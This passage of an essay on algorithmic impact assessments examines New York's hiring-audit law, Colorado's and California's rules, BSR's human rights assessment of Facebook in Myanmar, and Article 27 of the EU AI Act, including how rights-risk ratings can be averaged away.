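New York's experience partly supports the claim that a regulator cannot define impacts by decree. The ratio leaves out age, disability and pregnancy, all familiar grounds for discrimination in hiring. A tool that rejected everyone who stammered in a video interview could still pass with perfect scores. Auditors also applied the formula inconsistently. No ratio can exceed 1 under the city's definition, but Gerchick and colleagues found that 54 percent of the audits reported at least one that did, mostly because one auditing firm chose its comparison groups differently. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* has since ordered a study of how such hiring tools affect employees.

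But the law's worst weakness was its scope, which the city defined too loosely. A better measure would have achieved nothing at employers that had declared themselves exempt. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that employers should have to register an audit with the regulator before they use a tool, and that the regulator should publish all audits in one place. If the law also defined covered tools by what they do, rather than by how much weight a recruiter gives them, a missing audit would be evidence of a violation.

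New York is also an imperfect test, because the city did not act alone. It borrowed the ratio from federal practice and revised its rules after hearing from vendors, employers, auditors and campaigners. This process produced the loophole. Metcalf and colleagues want many parties to define impacts together, but in New York the companies facing the new duties had more influence over the rules than job seekers did.

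### Colorado's assessment duty

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, took almost the opposite approach and prescribed no formula. A business that used high-risk software in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans, housing or health care would have had to assess it every year and after any substantial change. Each assessment had to cover the system's purpose, data, performance measures and any foreseeable risk of discrimination, including discrimination based on age, disability or limited English.

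Colorado's act would have been harder to avoid than New York's law because it covered software whose output helped with a decision and could alter the outcome. An employer could not have escaped it by giving slightly more weight to an interview. But businesses would have chosen their own measures and kept the assessments in their files unless the state's attorney general, who alone could enforce the act, asked for them. Applicants would have had no published figures to compare, and companies would have had a lot of freedom to decide what counted as an impact.

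No company ever had to carry out one of these assessments, because legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189. The new law appears to swap the assessment duty for duties to tell people when software has influenced a decision about them and to give them ways to contest that decision. This may help a person whom a lender has wrongly refused. But finding out whether the software turns down similar people more often than others takes records of many decisions and someone with a duty to examine them.

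California's privacy regulations combine the two approaches. From January 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring, must notify people beforehand, explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The regulations also require risk assessments, due by the end of 2027 for systems already in use when the rules took effect.

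## Human rights assessments, from Facebook in Myanmar to the EU AI Act

In a human rights impact assessment, assessors take rights that governments have already agreed on, such as life, privacy and free expression, and examine how a company or system affects each one. These rights cover much more than the race and sex ratios in New York's hiring audits, so the assessment ought to reveal more kinds of harm.

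One of the best-known assessments examined Facebook's effect on human rights in Myanmar. About 650,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, had fled the country for Bangladesh, and United Nations investigators described how people used the platform to spread hatred of them. In 2018 Facebook hired Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a nonprofit consultancy with some 250 member companies, to carry out the assessment. Facebook commented on a draft, but BSR kept editorial control.

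### How hate speech became a risk to security

BSR staff visited Myanmar twice for the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), once to take part in meetings that Facebook ran and once independently. They consulted about 60 people, including activists, government officials and foreign investors. BSR then sorted Facebook's impacts under seven rights: security, privacy, freedom of expression, children's rights, nondiscrimination, standard of living and access to culture.

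Each right has a table of possible future harms. BSR judged the severity of each harm by how many people it could affect, how serious it would be for a victim, and whether a remedy could restore the victim's earlier position. BSR also considered how likely the harm was in the next five years, how closely Facebook was connected to it, and how much influence Facebook had.

A company's responsibilities depend on how it is connected to an impact. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which BSR followed, distinguish between causing an impact, contributing to it and being linked to it through a product. A company that causes or contributes to an impact should help repair the damage. A company that is only linked to it should use its influence to prevent further harm, but does not have to provide a remedy. BSR judged that Facebook was only linked to the security risks, because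 users had posted the material in breach of the company's rules.

That judgement depends partly on how BSR worded the risks. Most entries in the security table describe harmful posts or accounts that Facebook might fail to find and remove. BSR notes elsewhere that an algorithm ranks the posts in each user's News Feed, but no entry covers the possibility that the ranking spread hateful posts further. Such an entry would have made it harder to conclude that Facebook contributed nothing. Two of the seven tables, on standard of living and access to culture, list only opportunities, such as bringing Facebook's online marketplace to Myanmar.

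### Checking the criticism against the report

Metcalf and colleagues cite the Myanmar report as an assessment that records impacts but misses harms. They write that it mentions genocide exactly twice and never mentions the refugee crisis, and both claims are correct. The first mention of genocide is in a passage praising Facebook for banning military officials, and the second is in a passage about help for victims. The paper slightly misdescribes the second passage as being about Facebook providing remedies. BSR suggested only that Facebook tell victims about ways to seek justice, and stated that it was not asking the company to provide a remedy itself.

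The body of BSR's report names the Rohingya twice, in a discussion of citizenship and in a summary of the UN findings. BSR explained that its work was not a fact-finding mission and referred readers to the UN and others for the wider human rights situation. This division of labour is reasonable, but someone who read only BSR's report would not learn that hundreds of thousands of people had fled.

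The paper also understates its own case by mistakenly quoting a sentence about accounts that spread hate speech and escape removal as an "actual impact" on security. In BSR's report, that sentence describes a possible future risk. BSR recorded actual impacts only as broad categories, such as "privacy". It acknowledged that many of the risks had already occurred and were continuing, but its tables do not describe any past event or victim.

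### Public pressure as a forum

Only Facebook could decide what to do about the report, so Facebook was both the actor and the forum. According to Metcalf and colleagues, defenders of such assessments would reply that the public is a second forum, because companies want to avoid criticism, boycotts and damage to their reputation.

The Myanmar case gives this view some support. Facebook published the report in full, which companies rarely do, and GNI (2018), a privacy and free-expression body to which Facebook belonged, welcomed the decision. In *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar*, Allison-Hope wrote for BSR that publication should give the company a clear plan of action and stimulate further dialogue. In Facebook's response, *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) accepted that before 2018 the company had not done enough to stop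 people using the platform to incite violence. BSR had also urged Facebook to give evidence to any international investigation. In a later update to its announcement of the report, Facebook (2018) wrote that it had begun to give UN investigators data it had preserved.

But some of the biggest changes came before the assessment was published. Metcalf and colleagues partly credit it for Facebook's removal of accounts and pages tied to the military, including those of its commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing. Facebook removed them in August 2018, the month the UN mission published its findings and more than two months before the assessment came out. BSR was already working on the assessment by then and may have had some influence, but its report presents the bans as Facebook's own decision.

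Facebook also reported that it proactively found about 52 percent of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar in the second quarter of 2018, up from 13 percent in the last quarter of 2017. This figure is also a proxy, since it does not measure how many hateful posts stayed up.

Civil society groups had been raising concerns with Facebook since 2012, but one person told BSR that the company took real action only after a letter from such groups attracted attention. Another thought Facebook cared more about its reputation on Capitol Hill than about solutions in Myanmar. A boycott by local users was hardly realistic, because Facebook was effectively the internet for most people online in Myanmar. Most of those with the power to embarrass the company were therefore not at risk themselves.

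The public also has to understand what it is judging. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a commentary on the international law site Opinio Juris, called the report "anodyne" and objected that news outlets had presented it as an admission of fault, perhaps partly because of Facebook's accompanying note.

### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has made rights assessments a legal duty for some organisations. Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain "deployers", meaning organisations that use an AI system, to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk one. Under the text adopted in 2024, the duty applies to two groups:

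- public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, for most kinds of high-risk system;
- any organisation that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

Article 27 leaves out many uses of AI. A private company that screens job applicants with AI is using a high-risk system, but it does not need an assessment unless it provides a public service. A social network does not need one for its feed, although the Digital Services Act, another EU law, requires the largest platforms to assess their risks.

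The assessment has six parts:

1. how the organisation will use the system in its work;
2. for how long and how often it will use it;
3. which categories of people the system is likely to affect;
4. the specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account what the system's provider has disclosed;
5. how humans will oversee the system;
6. what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including who is responsible and how people can complain.

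Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, consider the fourth part crucial. It is closer to what Metcalf and colleagues want than BSR's tables are, because the assessor has to identify people first and then the harm they may suffer. But a lender that overlooks a group in the third part will have nothing to write about that group in the fourth. This is another instance of the assessor's regress.

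The organisation then sends its results to the national market surveillance authority, using a template that the EU's AI Office must draw up. For a bank, the authority will usually be its financial supervisor, which knows lending well but may know less about the people lenders turn down. The organisation does not have to wait for approval before using the system.

Public authorities must also enter a summary of their findings in an EU database, though entries on policing and migration go into a section closed to the public. Private lenders and insurers do not have to publish anything.

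The article also doesn't oblige anyone to consult affected people. The Act's preamble only suggests that organisations could involve those people's representatives where appropriate. The European Parliament's 2023 draft would have given equality bodies, consumer agencies and others six weeks to comment. Legislators dropped this from the final text, though Ferrigno and colleagues still describe it as a duty.

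The consequences of a poor assessment are uncertain. An organisation must update its assessment when circumstances change, and anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to the authority. But a person refused a loan will normally not have seen the bank's assessment. The Act sets maximum fines for breaches of many other duties, including deployers' general obligations, but not for breaches of Article 27, so penalties depend largely on national law.

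The duty was due to start in August 2026. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the EU has since postponed it to 2 December 2027 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

### Rating each right separately

Article 27 contains no method for deciding whether a risk is serious. Public bodies have begun to offer methods, and two of them attracted attention in late 2026.

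The Catalan data protection authority released free software in October. According to *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026), the user selects the rights a system affects and gives each one four risk ratings on a four-level scale. The user then adds safeguards and calculates the remaining risk.

The other method comes from a May 2026 note that the European Commission's research department wrote for scientists seeking EU funds. Assessors rate the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high, depending on how likely and serious the harm is, how many people it could affect and how hard it would be to undo. The note rules out numeric scores and averaging across rights. It is advice on research ethics, and the Commission states that it is not official EU guidance.

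The two methods have a lot in common. Alessandro Mantelero, a professor at the Politecnico di Torino, wrote the Commission's note and led the group behind the Catalan model. Both methods rate each right on four levels. The more important contrast is with methods that combine everything into one figure, as Canada's questionnaire does.

Suppose a bank assesses a credit-scoring system that gives lower scores to people from neighbourhoods where a minority lives. The bank rates the risk of discrimination as very high and the risks to three other rights as medium or low. It then encrypts its records, which reduces the risk to personal data. The table shows what happens if the bank converts its ratings into numbers from 1 (low) to 4 (very high) and averages them.

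| | Nondiscrimination | Data protection | Consumer protection | Free expression | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment | Very high (4) | Medium (2) | Medium (2) | Low (1) | 2.25 |
| After encryption | Very high (4) | Low (1) | Medium (2) | Low (1) | 2.00 |

The average suggests a medium and falling risk, although nothing has changed for the minority applicants. The bank could also have added two more rights that the system hardly affects, which would have lowered its first result to 1.83 and made the system look safer. If the bank reports each right separately, the "very high" stays visible in every version.

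Even with separate ratings, the number of people affected counts towards the level for each right, so a severe effect on a small group could get a moderate rating. For example, a model might refuse almost every recent refugee for lack of a local credit history. The bank also chooses which rights to rate. The Commission's note helps with this choice by giving examples of how AI can affect rights in 35 articles of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and it lists credit scoring as a possible threat to consumer protection.

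### What assessors do in practice

Few people have experience with these assessments yet. For *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries in early 2025. Five had carried out a fundamental rights assessment, and 16 had not done one or did not know what it was. The duty to carry out these assessments had not started, and some of the professionals worked outside the EU, so the findings don't show that organisations were breaking the law.

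The interviews are more informative about the data protection assessments that EU privacy law already requires, which many organisations are likely to use as a starting point. Fourteen of the professionals used methods they or their organisations had developed. Twelve had no explicit criteria for judging whether an assessment was good enough. Eleven said the people whose data an organisation uses were rarely or never involved, while five said they involved them. The reasons for leaving people out included cost, confidentiality and clients who saw no point in involving them.

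One participant raised a problem specific to Article 27. The organisation using an AI system must assess it, but a more powerful company may have built it. A small lender may find that a scoring model is unfair but be unable to make the developer fix it. The lender could decline to use the model, but in Bovens's terms the duty to give an account falls on an actor that controls only part of what it must explain.

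Developers do not seem to fill this gap by consulting affected people. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems and interviewed ten of them. Of those surveyed, 28 percent said their system affected the general public, but only 4 percent had involved the public in its development. For affected people who were not users, the figures were 32 and 11 percent. Developers who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve that group.

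When developers did consult outsiders, they mostly asked them to test prototypes or check whether a product was easy to use. By then the company had usually decided what the system was for. One interviewee had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but managers focused on the company's reputation. If bad press threatened the numbers, the interviewee said, "we'll do a bit". Defenders of public pressure would predict roughly this response, but it also suggests that such pressure may achieve little.

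Wairimu and colleagues found participants through their own contacts and referrals, and Kallina and colleagues recruited most of theirs through a paid survey platform. The percentages are therefore rough estimates, though the two studies' findings broadly agree.

### The case for a standard template

Some of the privacy professionals wanted a single method or template for the whole EU. When each organisation devises its own method, a regulator cannot easily compare two banks' assessments, and a small organisation has to pay someone to design a process. Several also wanted to build rights assessments on existing data protection ones to save time and money. Article 27 allows organisations to reuse relevant work, and some interviewees worried about "assessment fatigue" without this reuse.

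Reusing a data protection assessment saves work but may leave other rights neglected. The Commission warns in its note that, in practice, these assessments cover little besides data protection. A bank that adds a page on fundamental rights to its usual privacy form may describe in detail how it stores applicants' records but say very little about which applicants it refuses.

Templates also encourage people to tick boxes. One interviewee told Wairimu and colleagues that a good template can make sure people fill in every field, but not that their answers are correct. Johnson and Heidari's exercise with students suggested that a form also influences which harms people notice. If the AI Office's template leaves out a type of harm, thousands of organisations could overlook it.

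A template seems worth having if it standardises the questions and the evidence while leaving the list of harms open. It could include questions about which affected people the organisation consulted, what they said and what changed as a result, even though the law does not require consultation. An organisation that had consulted nobody would then have to say so in writing. For private lenders and insurers, however, only the authority would be sure to see the answers, and borrowers and consumer groups could not compare companies' assessments.
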